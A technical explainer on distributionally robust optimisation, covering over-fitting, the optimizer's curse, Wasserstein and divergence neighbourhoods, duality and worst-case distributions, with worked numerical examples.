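# Distributionally robust prediction: training on worst-case distributions near the data to prevent over-fitting

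## Why a model that fits its data can fail on new data

Distributionally robust prediction is a method of fitting a statistical model so that its error stays low under every probability distribution close to the observed data, not just on the data itself. It belongs to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a field that grew out of operations research, statistics and control theory. People use DRO to stock shops, choose portfolios and train classifiers, among other things. The method addresses the old problem that a model that fits a finite sample closely often does worse on data from outside that sample.

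### Loss, training and over-fitting

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, for example the squared difference between a predicted price and the actual one, or 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The notation ℓ(θ, z) means the loss of a model with parameters θ on a data point z, which contains both the inputs and the outcome. If the data points come from a probability distribution P, the model's expected loss is the average of ℓ(θ, z) over everything P can produce, weighted by probability. A modeller wants to make the expected loss small but cannot compute it without knowing P, and has only N observed points, z₁ to z_N.

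The standard workaround is to replace P with the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N observed points a weight of 1/N and everything else a weight of zero. Expected loss under this distribution is the average loss on the sample, (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ), and ordinary training picks the θ that minimises it. Statisticians call this procedure empirical risk minimisation, and operations researchers call it sample average approximation. As Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021) note in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of expected loss for a single model fixed in advance, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repeated samples. This no longer holds when the same sample is also used to choose the model.

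Over-fitting means learning features of the sample that do not recur in new data. It shows up as a gap between the loss on the sample and the out-of-sample error, which is the loss on data not used to fit or tune the model. Reppen and Soner (2020), who call it over-learning, measured it in *Deep Empirical Risk Minimization in finance* on an investment problem with a known best solution. They trained small neural networks, with three hidden layers of ten units, on 100,000 simulated market histories. Performance in and out of sample differed by 1.5% when the market had 10 sources of randomness, and by 24% when it had 100, even though they stopped training early to limit over-fitting. When they let training run for 100 to 200 passes through the data, the network beat the true optimum by 30% on the training histories, while its results on other histories quickly got worse. No strategy that uses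 only past prices can beat that optimum on average, so the network's trades had come to depend on what each training history would do next.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among a handful of predictors is enough to cause over-fitting, even without a neural network. Suppose that ten predictors all have a true expected loss of exactly 10, and that a modeller measures each one with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Each measurement is unbiased, but the modeller keeps the predictor with the lowest measured loss. The lowest of ten such measurements is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true value, so the chosen predictor has an average measured loss of about 8.46 but an expected loss of 10 on new data.

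The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their figures, the average disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations for two equal candidates, 0.85 for three and 1.03 for four (reproduced in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). It keeps rising with more candidates, but more and more slowly.

The proof compares the chosen predictor, C, with the truly best one, B. C's measured loss is no higher than B's, because the modeller chose C for having the lowest measured loss, and C's true loss is no lower than B's, because B is the best. C's shortfall (true loss minus measured loss) is therefore at least as large as B's. B does not depend on the noise, so its shortfall averages zero, and C's must average zero or more. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) gives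 a version that covers ordinary training over any family of models, however large. On average, the lowest loss attainable on the sample is no higher than the lowest expected loss attainable if P were known, and the fitted model's expected loss is no lower than that minimum.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the fault lies in the estimate. The decision may be sensible even when the forecast of its value is too optimistic. In the example above, the choice does no harm because all ten predictors are equally good. Gelman compares the curse to the winner's curse in auctions, where the lowest bidder for a contract has probably underestimated the cost of the work.

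Disappointment is smaller when the candidates really differ, because the best one then wins more often on merit. This effect is weaker than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their original paper, three candidates spaced one standard deviation apart produced an average disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced that number to an error in their simulation and replaced it with 0.54, even though the decision maker picks the best candidate 73% of the time. Disappointment is also smaller when the measurement errors are correlated. Models scored on one sample share its quirks, so their errors tend to move together, and ten real predictors would probably show a smaller gap than 1.54. But training a model of any size amounts to a search over far more than ten candidates, which widens the gap.

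### A small sample or a different source

In all of these examples, the new data come from the same source as the old, and the model does worse on them only because a finite sample represents its source imperfectly. A model can also fail because the source has changed by the time someone uses the model. A lender who fits a model of loan defaults during a boom and applies it in a recession has this problem, even with data on a million borrowers.

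Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish these two causes in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* and say that DRO is meant to address both. They assign a third cause, errors and outliers in the training data, to classical robust statistics, where the statistician tries to undo the effects of corruption that has already occurred.

More data reduces sampling error but not the error caused by a change in the data's source. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) describes sampling error as perhaps the mildest cause of poor generalisation, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of data points. Four times the data therefore halves it. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, find that ordinary training offers no protection against a change of source. In their analysis,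 the extra loss can grow in direct proportion to the distance between the old distribution and the new one, and they construct a case in which that rate cannot be improved.

They also observe that most published guarantees for the robust alternative require the set of distributions it protects against to shrink towards nothing as the sample grows. Used that way, the method is a remedy for over-fitting but offers little protection against a lasting change in the source of the data. Later sections consider which of these two failures robust methods address in practice.

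### The usual remedies

Regularisation adds to the training loss a penalty on large or complex model parameters. A common form minimises (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ) + λ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Large parameters let a model bend sharply to pass near individual points, and the penalty discourages this. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while a very high λ means the data have little effect on the model.

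Modellers cannot use the sample average to choose λ, because it is always best with no penalty. Instead, they set aside part of the data, called the validation data, fit the model on the rest for several values of λ, and keep the value that scores best on the validation data. They also use validation data to decide when to stop training a neural network, as Reppen and Soner did.

Validation is also subject to the optimizer's curse. Choosing the best of ten values of λ by their scores on validation data would make the winner look better than it is, for the same reason as with the ten predictors above. Estimating out-of-sample error without this bias therefore requires separate data that was not used for fitting or choosing.

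Smith and Winkler proposed a different, Bayesian remedy: combine each measurement with a prior belief about how good such candidates tend to be, and choose the candidate with the best combined estimate. If the prior is correct, the average disappointment is zero. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior.

Validation data from the same source as the training data can be used to detect that a model has fitted noise, but not to measure how it will perform after a future change in the data.

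### Training against an adversary

The robust alternative replaces the sample average with a game between two players. The modeller moves first and picks a model. An imaginary adversary looks at the model and picks a probability distribution, with the aim of making the model's expected loss as high as possible. The adversary may not pick just anything: the distribution has to lie in a neighbourhood, a set of distributions near the empirical one. Knowing that this reply will come, the modeller picks the model whose worst case is least bad. In symbols, the modeller solves

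min over θ of [ max over Q in the neighbourhood of E_Q ℓ(θ, z) ],

where E_Q is the average under the distribution Q. The inner maximum is the robust loss of the model θ.

Suppose model A has an average loss of 8 on the sample, but some distribution in the neighbourhood would raise it to 14. Model B has an average loss of 9 and a worst case of 11. Ordinary training picks A, while the robust method picks B for its lower worst-case loss. If the sample turns out to represent the source accurately, the robust method's conservatism has raised the loss by 1 with no benefit. If the neighbourhood contains only the empirical distribution, the adversary has no other distribution to choose, so the robust method is the same as ordinary training.

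Robust training counters the optimizer's curse, which makes ordinary training tend to underestimate a model's true expected loss. If the neighbourhood is large enough to contain the true distribution P, the adversary can choose P, so the robust loss is at least as high as the true expected loss. The more other distributions the neighbourhood contains, the larger the overestimate can be. Nearness is most commonly defined by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. For some models, robust training is equivalent to the older remedy of adding a penalty to ordinary training.

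### From Scarf's inventory problem to Wasserstein neighbourhoods

The economist Herbert Scarf set up the first well-known game of this kind in 1958, in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*. A newsvendor buys copies at a cost c, sells them at a price p, and throws away whatever is left. If the seller knows the distribution of demand, the best order is a textbook calculation. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and asked which order gives the best result under the worst demand distribution with those two values. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, restate his answer. With η = 1 − c/p, the seller should order

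μ + (σ/2) · (2η − 1) / √(η(1 − η)),

or nothing at all if the profit margin is very thin.

Scarf used a mean demand of 50 and a variance of 50. With these values, if a copy costs a tenth of its price, the formula gives an order of 59.4, while a seller who knows that demand is normal orders 59.1. Guarding against the worst case barely changes the order. If a copy costs a hundredth of its price, the formula gives 84.8 and the seller who knows that demand is normal orders 66.4, so guarding against the worst case means buying over a quarter more stock.

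The worst-case distribution looks odd because it allows only two values. In the first case, demand is about 48 with probability 0.9 and about 71 with probability 0.1. Critics took this as evidence that the approach prepares for situations nobody will meet. Das and colleagues answer that the order is what matters in practice, and they show that Scarf's order is also the best one for a smooth demand distribution with a heavy tail, in which very large values are rare but not negligible.

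Early work after Scarf mostly used his kind of set, which contains every distribution with a given mean, variance or similar summary. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) that very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so the set always includes implausible ones, even when there is enough data to rule them out. A separate line of work, which began with Allen Soyster in 1973, dropped probabilities and protected against the worst value in a given range, which often proved too cautious. In the 2010s researchers turned to neighbourhoods centred on the empirical distribution, with a radius that the modeller can reduce as data accumulate.

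The best available methods for finding the worst case in the Wasserstein version were slow and could miss it. In *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) proved that for many common losses the worst case can be found by solving a convex optimisation problem of finite size, often a linear programme that standard software can solve. They also showed how to choose the radius so that, with a stated level of confidence, the robust loss is an upper bound on the expected loss on new data.

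## How the neighbourhood around the data is defined

The usual measure of nearness is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if both were piles of earth. Gaspard Monge pioneered the underlying theory of optimal transport in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich formalised it in 1942, according to a 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues.

### The Wasserstein distance

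For a data set of two points, (x, y) = (1, 2) and (−1, 0), where x is the input and y the outcome, the empirical distribution P̂ puts probability 1/2 on each point. Turning P̂ into another distribution Q requires a transport plan, or coupling, which states how much probability moves from each data point to each point of Q. If Q has finitely many points, the plan is a table with a row for each data point and a column for each point of Q. Each row must sum to the weight of its data point, which is 1/N for N data points, and each column must sum to the weight of its point in Q.

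The ground cost d(z, z′) is the distance between two single points z and z′. The Wasserstein distance of order p is

W_p(Q, P̂) = ( min over π of E_π[ d(z, z′)^p ] )^(1/p),

where π stands for a transport plan and E_π is the average over all the probability that the plan assigns, including any that stays where it is. To calculate it, raise each distance moved to the power p, average, choose the plan with the lowest average, and take the p-th root. The root brings the result back to the units of the ground cost. Without it, moving everything by 0.5 would give 0.25 at order 2 and 0.125 at order 3.

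Lowering both inputs by 0.5 gives the points (0.5, 2) and (−1.5, 0), and this new distribution is at distance 0.5 from the data at every order. One plan moves each half of the probability by 0.5, straight to its lowered point. No plan gives a smaller distance, because the average input has fallen by 0.5 and the average distance moved cannot be less than that. Sending (1, 2) to (−1.5, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0.5, 2) instead would move the inputs by 2.5 and 1.5 and change the outcomes as well.

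The neighbourhood of radius δ, called a ball, is the set of all distributions Q with W_p(Q, P̂) ≤ δ. With δ = 0.5, the shifted distribution lies on the ball's edge. The ball also contains continuous distributions, such as the one that spreads each data point evenly over all inputs within 0.5 of it. A modeller who knows that some values are impossible, such as negative prices, can exclude distributions that use them. A modeller who trusts recent data more can centre the ball on a version of the data that gives recent points more weight.

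### Distances between data points

The ground cost determines which changes are easy for the adversary to make. Suppose a lender records each borrower's age in years and income in dollars and uses the ordinary straight-line distance. Changing an income by one dollar then counts as much as changing an age by one year. If the lender records income in thousands of dollars instead, a $1,000 change in income counts as much as a one-year change in age. Modellers often avoid this dependence on units by dividing each feature by its standard deviation. This assumes that how much a feature varies between people indicates how much it might change in future, which may not be true.

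The modeller also chooses a norm, which combines the changes in all the features into one number. Suppose a point has 100 features and the adversary may move it by up to δ. If the adversary changes every feature by the same amount, that amount can be at most δ/100 under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. The limit is δ/10 under the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance, and δ under the ℓ∞ norm, which counts only the largest change.

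*Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) tests the choice of norm, using a smoothed variant of the Wasserstein distance. For logistic regression, a standard classification method, test accuracy was 71.3% with ℓ∞, 68.9% with ℓ2 and 56.4% with ℓ1. Some of this gap may come from adjustments to the norms, because the experimenters squared the ℓ2 norm, divided the ℓ1 norm by five and doubled the ℓ∞ norm. For linear regression, the norm made almost no difference.

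The ground cost need not be a true distance. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) requires little more than that the cost be nonnegative, and zero for identical points, and none of the costs it uses is a true distance on the data. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, note that many of their results still hold when the cost of moving from z to z′ differs from the cost of moving back. A lender who thinks applicants overstate their incomes more often than they understate them could set a lower ground cost for downward changes in income than for upward ones.

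Another option is to learn the ground cost from data. *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport* (2026) describes several ways to do this and adds one that calculates the cost directly from paired observations of an old distribution and a new one. Someone preparing for a change that has not happened yet has no such pairs and would have to assume that the change will resemble past ones.

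### Whether labels may change

The modeller must also decide whether the adversary may change the outcome, y. Setting the ground cost of any change in y to infinity prevents such changes. Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this for classification, where y is a class label, but let both inputs and outcomes change in regression, where y is a number.

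Forbidding label changes also fixes the share of each label. In the two-point example, every distribution in the neighbourhood would still have y = 2 half the time and y = 0 half the time. A lender who forbids label changes has no protection against a rise in the share of borrowers who default, because the neighbourhood covers only changes in the features of defaulters and non-defaulters.

A finite cost for flipping a label allows some labels to change. If that cost is 10, the order is 1 and the radius is 0.5, the adversary can flip at most 5% of the labels, and if it flips that many, it cannot change the inputs. *TPO* (2026) applies this idea to training language models on human preferences, with one cost for changing the prompt and another for flipping a label.

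### The order p

The order determines how the adversary can divide its budget between data points. At infinite order, the distance between two distributions is the longest move in the best plan, even if very little probability moves that far. The adversary therefore cannot move any probability further than δ. This matches adversarial training, which alters each input by at most a fixed amount.

At a finite order, the adversary can leave most of the data alone and spend the whole budget on a few points. If it moves only a share w of the probability, it can move that share a distance of δ/w^(1/p). For δ = 0.5 this gives:

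| Share of probability moved | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half (one of the two points) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |

*Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) describes finite orders p in similar terms. Each data point has its own allowance, and the allowances can differ as long as the average of their p-th powers is at most δ^p.

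The Wasserstein distance between two distributions stays the same or grows as its order p rises, so a ball of fixed radius shrinks and robust training with it becomes less conservative. Suppose every data point is 0, the loss is the amount by which a value exceeds 1, and the ball's radius δ is 0.5. At order 1, the robust loss is 0.5, which the adversary approaches by moving a tiny share of the probability very far. At order 2, it is 0.0625, because the adversary's best option is to move 6.25% of the probability to the value 2. At infinite order, it is zero, because no point can move farther than 0.5.

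For some losses, the worst-case expected loss is infinite if the order is too low. For a linear model with a slope of 1 and a squared loss, at order 1 with δ = 0.5, moving 1% of the probability by 50 adds about 0.01 × 50² = 25 to the expected loss. Moving 0.01% by 5,000 uses the same budget and adds about 2,500. Moving ever smaller probabilities farther increases the loss without limit. The robust squared loss is infinite at any order below 2, so Stefansson and colleagues consider only orders of 2 and above.

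Another drawback is that high orders exclude heavy-tailed distributions, which Li and Mao define as those with a finite mean but an infinite variance. A distribution can be at a finite order-p distance from a finite data set only if the average of its p-th powers is finite. At order 2 and above, every heavy-tailed distribution is therefore infinitely far from the data, and increasing δ does not bring it into the neighbourhood.

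Li and Mao illustrate this with Pareto distributions, in which the probability of exceeding x is (1 + x/β)^(−γ). The number β sets the scale and γ sets how fast the tail thins out. If γ = 1.5 and all the data are again at 0, the order-1 distance is 2β, so a ball of radius 0.1 contains every such distribution with β up to 0.05. At order 2 the distance is infinite for every β, so no ball of finite radius contains any of them. This matters to investors, for example, since returns may have a heavy tail. Cutting off the tail at any finite value makes the order-2 distance finite, and the modeller then loses protection only against values beyond the cut.

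### A compromise between low and high orders

Li and Mao propose a repair that changes how the moves are averaged. Order 1 limits the average distance moved over all the probability, and infinite order limits the longest move. Their alternative limits the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of the distance moved, which is the average over the fraction of the probability that moves furthest. If that fraction is 1 − α, then α = 0 gives order 1, and letting α approach 1 gives infinite order.

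For α below 1, the CVaR of the distance moved is between the average distance and 1/(1 − α) times that average. It is therefore finite whenever the average is, so the ball can still contain heavy-tailed distributions. In the Pareto example, with α = 0.99 and a radius of 0.1, the ball contains the distributions with β up to about 0.0016. These have the same kind of tail as before but are about 32 times closer to the data.

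Li and Mao prove that, for a convex loss whose slope never exceeds L and data that can take any value, the robust loss is the larger of two simpler robust losses. The first is over a ball of infinite order and radius δ. The second is over a ball of order 1 and radius (1 − α)δ, and equals the average loss on the data plus L(1 − α)δ. In the earlier example, where all the data are at 0 and there is a loss only above 1, setting α = 0.9 makes the first zero and the second 0.05. The robust loss is therefore 0.05, slightly below the 0.0625 for order 2, even though the ball includes heavy-tailed distributions.

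With this repair, a mixture of two permitted transport plans can exceed the limit, which makes the worst case harder to find. Li and Mao also offer a version based on expectiles, another way of giving extra weight to long moves. This version is easier to compute when the data are restricted to a certain range.

The case for the repair is mathematical, not experimental, and it has two gaps. The repair cannot help with squared loss, because the robust squared loss is infinite whenever the neighbourhood contains distributions whose inputs have infinite variance. Li and Mao do guarantee that the robust loss is an upper bound on the expected loss on new data, but they assume that the true distribution has light tails. Their guarantee therefore does not cover the heavy-tailed distributions that the neighbourhood includes.

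Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study a different compromise that changes the ground cost. Moves of up to δ have zero cost, and longer moves incur a penalty that depends on how far they exceed δ. The adversary therefore exceeds δ only where an especially damaging point is nearby.

### Neighbourhoods that reweight the data

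A modeller can also measure how much the probability of each point changes, rather than how far probability moves. The best-known such measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q gives the i-th data point probability qᵢ and puts no probability elsewhere, its KL divergence from the empirical distribution is Σ qᵢ log(N qᵢ). If Q puts any probability outside the data, the divergence is infinite. A KL ball around the empirical distribution therefore contains only reweighted versions of the data.

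In the two-point example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a KL divergence of 0.37, and putting all the weight on one point gives 0.69, the largest finite value possible. A ball of at least that radius contains every reweighting of the two points, but it does not contain the distribution with both inputs lowered by 0.5, and would not even if they were lowered by only a millionth.

The Wasserstein distance can rank the same changes in the opposite order. Changing equal weights to 0.9 on (1, 2) and 0.1 on (−1, 0) moves 0.4 of the probability a straight-line distance of 2.83, so the order-1 Wasserstein distance is 1.13. This is more than twice the distance for the shift by 0.5, and it becomes infinite if labels may not change. A KL ball therefore suits a lender who expects a different mix of the same kinds of borrower, while a Wasserstein ball suits one who expects borrowers' features to move away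 from the values in the data.

KL can rank distributions misleadingly even when they use the same set of values, as Gao and Kleywegt show with greyscale images. They describe each image by the share of its pixels at each of 256 brightness levels. A camera has recorded the true image with too little contrast, and the modeller wants a neighbourhood of this recording that includes the true image. The KL divergence from the recording is 5.05 for the true image but only 2.33 for another image so dark that few details are visible, so any KL ball large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is smaller for the true image (30.7) than for the dark one (84.0). KL gives the wrong ranking because it compares the shares at each brightness level separately, without accounting for how close the levels are to each other.

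Some divergences let the adversary move probability away from the observed points. One, as Kuhn and colleagues explain in their 2024 survey, is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In a total variation ball of radius 0.1, the adversary can move 10% of the probability anywhere. Reversing the roles of the two distributions in the KL divergence also lets some probability leave the data, and Gao and Kleywegt object that the permitted amount does not depend on how extreme the destination is. Many authors add a rule that keeps all the probability on the data.

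Total variation is also a Wasserstein distance, with a ground cost of 1 for any move and 0 for staying put. *TPO* uses it for the mix of groups in the training data, since no two groups are naturally closer than any other two.

Divergences have a statistical advantage when sampling error is the only concern. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result that, in large samples, the reversed KL ball with a suitably shrinking radius gives the least conservative upper confidence bound on a model's expected loss. This result assumes the data come from the distribution the model will face, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold if the source changes.

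The two approaches can also be combined. Birrell and Shen analyse a neighbourhood in which the adversary first reweights the data points and then moves them. A single limit applies to the divergence and the transport cost combined. They cite earlier experiments in which adding the reweighting step to adversarial training made models more robust to altered inputs.

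## How the worst-case distribution is found

The neighbourhood contains infinitely many distributions, so a computer cannot find the robust loss by trying them all. Even checking whether a given distribution belongs to the neighbourhood can be too hard. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that computing a Wasserstein distance is #P-hard even when one distribution is uniform on a cube and the other has only two points. No known algorithm solves a #P-hard problem like this one in a reasonable time when there are many dimensions.

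One way to shrink the search is to prove that some worst-case distribution has a limited number of points. In 2012 Wozabal proved that, with N data points, N + 3 points are enough for any continuous, bounded loss. Others later lowered this to N + 2 and then N + 1, according to a 2024 survey by Kuhn and colleagues. The computer then has to find only the points' positions and probabilities. But for 1,000 data points of ten numbers each, N + 3 points still mean 11,032 unknowns. The problem is also not convex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a distribution that is worse than those near it but not the worst overall.

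### A price for moving probability

Strong duality is a theorem that replaces this search with a much smaller one. For a Wasserstein neighbourhood of order p and radius δ > 0,

robust loss of θ = min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λδ^p + (1/N) Σᵢ max over z of { ℓ(θ, z) − λ d(z, zᵢ)^p } ].

In the original problem, the average of d^p over all the probability may not exceed δ^p. The formula replaces this limit with a penalty of λ per unit of d^p. The expression in braces is the loss at z minus the penalty for moving the data point zᵢ to z. Maximising it gives the adversary's best destination for that point, which may be where it already is. The sum averages these maximum values over all N points, and λδ^p is the average penalty when the limit is reached. This leaves a separate search around each data point and a search for one number, λ.

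Any λ ≥ 0 gives an upper bound on the robust loss. A distribution within the radius uses at most δ^p of transport, so its transport penalty is at most λδ^p. Its expected loss is its average penalized loss (the loss minus the penalty) plus that penalty. The average penalized loss cannot exceed the average of the highest penalized losses attainable from each data point, so that average plus λδ^p is an upper bound. By strong duality, the lowest of these bounds equals the robust loss.

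Gao and Kleywegt proved this by building distributions whose expected loss comes as close as desired to the lowest bound. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) gave a shorter proof in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, which treats the robust loss as a function of the budget δ^p. An equal mixture of two distributions needs at most the average of their budgets, and its expected loss is the average of their losses. The curve of robust loss against budget is therefore concave, with diminishing returns to extra budget. A concave curve is fully described by the straight lines that touch it from above. The line with slope λ is the bound for the multiplier λ, so the best λ is the slope of the curve at the chosen budget, or the rate at which the robust loss rises as the budget increases.

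The formula can fail at radius zero. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, all the data are at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The ordinary loss is 0, but the robust loss is 1 at every positive radius, because the adversary can move all the probability an arbitrarily small distance away from 0. When data points lie at a jump in the loss, even a tiny neighbourhood can give a very different result from ordinary training.

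Strong duality also simplifies training. Instead of minimising over θ while an adversary maximises over distributions, the modeller minimises over θ and λ together, as in ordinary training with one extra parameter and a modified loss.

### The worst case for the two-point data

The data points are again (1, 2) and (−1, 0), with the predictor y = x and squared loss. The predictor is too low by 1 at both points, so its ordinary loss is 1. The order is 2 and the radius is 0.5, so the budget is 0.25, and the outcomes cannot change.

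If the adversary lowers an input by t, the prediction falls by t and the error grows to 1 + t. The payoff is (1 + t)² − λt². At a price of 1 or less, this grows without limit as t increases. At a higher price, the best move is t = 1/(λ − 1), and the payoff from it is λ/(λ − 1). The two points have the same error, so the robust loss is

min over λ > 1 of [ 0.25λ + λ/(λ − 1) ].

The derivative, 0.25 − 1/(λ − 1)², is zero at λ = 3, where the expression equals 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25. Other prices give higher bounds:

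| Price λ | Best move for each point | Budget used (limit 0.25) | Bound on the robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 3.375 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 2.5 |

With a movement penalty of 2, the adversary's best moves would use four times its budget, and with a penalty of 5 they would use only a quarter of it. With a penalty of 3, they use the budget exactly.

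Those moves turn the data into (0.5, 2) and (−1.5, 0), which is the shifted distribution from the previous section, at distance 0.5. Both errors are now 1.5, so the expected loss is 1.5² = 2.25. No distribution in the neighbourhood can have a higher expected loss than this bound, so this is a worst-case distribution. Using the whole budget to move one point by 0.71 would give an expected loss of only 1.96. Because the multiplier is 3, raising the budget slightly, from 0.25 to 0.26, increases the robust loss by about 0.03.

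### What worst-case distributions look like

In the two-point example, each data point moves as a whole to a single destination. More generally, Gao and Kleywegt show that when a worst-case distribution exists, there is one in which every data point goes to a destination with the highest payoff and at most one point is split between two destinations. This gives the N + 1 points mentioned above.

The adversary splits a point when the remaining budget is too small to move all of it. Suppose engineers have ten measurements of the load on a bridge that fails at 100 tonnes. Three are 99, 98 and 96 tonnes, and the rest are 90 or less. The loss is 1 if the bridge fails and 0 if it does not, so the robust loss is the highest probability of failure in the neighbourhood. At order 1 with a radius of 0.5 tonnes, the adversary can move the ten points by 5 tonnes in total. It makes the shortest moves first,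 raising 99 to 100 with 1 tonne of the budget and 98 to 100 with 2. The remaining 2 tonnes are enough for half of the move from 96, so half of that point's probability goes to 100 and half stays. The worst-case probability of failure is 2.5 out of 10, or 25%, although no measurement reached 100.

The penalty here is 0.25 per tonne. Raising the third point by 4 tonnes therefore incurs a penalty of 1, which cancels the 1 it adds to the loss. Since moving the point and leaving it give the same penalized loss, the adversary can move half of the point's weight and leave the other half in place.

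If the loss is concave in the data, no point needs to split. For example, a buyer who chooses the cheaper of two suppliers once their prices are known pays the smaller price, which is a concave function of the two prices. Replacing two destinations with their average raises the buyer's expected cost or leaves it the same, and does not increase the transport needed. A worst-case distribution with N points therefore exists.

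Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend worst-case distributions for stress tests, which check a proposed decision against the conditions that would hurt it most. They give a second convex problem for losses that are the maximum of K concave functions. It divides each data point into up to K parts, one for each function, and chooses how large each part is and where it moves. Its solution gives a worst-case distribution if there is one, and otherwise a sequence of distributions whose expected losses approach the robust loss.

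### When no worst case exists

In the previous section's example, where all the data is at 0 and the loss is the amount by which a value exceeds 1, the robust loss at order 1 with δ = 0.5 is 0.5, but no allowed distribution reaches it. Moving 1% of the probability to 50 gives an expected loss of 0.49, and moving 0.01% to 5,000 gives 0.4999. The expected loss is always below 0.5 because the loss at every value other than 0 is smaller than the distance from 0, and the average distance can be at most 0.5.

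If values above 2 are impossible, a worst case exists. The adversary moves a quarter of the probability to 2, and the robust loss falls to 0.25. For losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that a worst-case distribution exists at order 1 if the possible values form a closed and bounded set, or if the loss itself is concave. According to the tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues, a worst-case distribution always exists for these losses at finite orders above 1. The losses grow at most in proportion to the distance moved, while the penalty for the move grows faster.

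Some convex losses do have a worst-case distribution at order 1 when the data can take any value, although the tutorial also states that none do. If the loss is the value itself, raising every data point by δ gives the highest possible expected loss. The tutorial's statement does hold for convex losses that are less steep at every data point than they become further away, like the one in the example.

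Gao and Kleywegt give a more general test for whether a worst-case distribution exists, based on how fast the loss grows. Their growth rate is the limit of the ratio of the increase in loss to the transport cost d^p as the destination moves further away. A Lagrange multiplier on the transport constraint can't be optimal if it is below the growth rate, because the increase in loss minus the multiplier times the transport cost would then be unbounded. For data that are vectors of real numbers, a worst-case distribution exists whenever the optimal multiplier is strictly above the growth rate. In the two-point example, the growth rate is 1 and the optimal multiplier is 3. In the example without a worst case, both are 1.

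### Why squared loss needs order 2

The duality formula explains why, as the previous section noted, the robust squared loss is infinite at orders below 2. For a linear model with fixed outcomes, the squared error minus the transport penalty is (|r| + t‖θ‖)² − λt^p after an input moves a distance t in the most damaging direction. Here r is the model's original error at that data point, and ‖θ‖ measures the size of the model's slopes. The squared term grows like t², so if p is below 2, it eventually outgrows λt^p however large λ is. The maximum over t is therefore infinite for every λ, and so is the robust loss. In the two-point example at order 1, even with λ = 1,000, moving an input by 10,000 adds a penalty of 10 million but raises the squared error to about 100 million.

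A smaller radius does not help. The only exception, as Stefansson and colleagues note, is a model with all its slopes at zero, because its predictions do not depend on the inputs. Robust training with squared loss at an order below 2 would therefore always choose such a model, regardless of the data.

The problem disappears if the possible inputs are bounded, because the adversary can no longer move probability arbitrarily far. Otherwise, the modeller has to match the order to the loss. Gao and Kleywegt recommend an order high enough to keep the growth rate finite. Order 1 is enough for absolute error and other losses that grow in proportion to distance.

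### Losses that lead to a convex problem

Even with strong duality, the computer must still search around each data point for the highest payoff, which can be hard. The search is easy when the loss is concave in the data, because the payoff is then concave too and any local maximum is also the global maximum. If the loss is the largest of K concave functions, the computer can search each function separately and keep the best result.

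Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use this to turn the calculation into a convex problem of finite size, provided that the possible data values form a closed convex set. Their result is for order 1, and the tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues extends it to higher orders. If the loss is also convex in θ, the modeller can find the best θ by solving the same convex problem.

Straight lines count as concave, so absolute error qualifies: it is the larger of the prediction minus the outcome and the outcome minus the prediction. So does the hinge loss used in support vector machines, a standard method of classification. For the two-point data with the predictor y = θx, absolute error, order 1 and δ = 0.5, the problem is to minimise

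0.5λ + (s₁ + s₂)/2, subject to λ ≥ |θ|, s₁ ≥ |θ − 2| and s₂ ≥ |θ|.

Here s₁ and s₂ are the largest values, at the two data points, of the loss minus λ times the distance the input moves. The condition λ ≥ |θ| rules out values of λ so small that this difference would keep growing as an input moved further away. Each absolute value can be written as two linear conditions, so this is a linear programme. For θ = 1, the solution is λ = s₁ = s₂ = 1, with a robust loss of 1.5. θ can also be treated as an unknown, and λ then penalises large slopes, as regularisation does.

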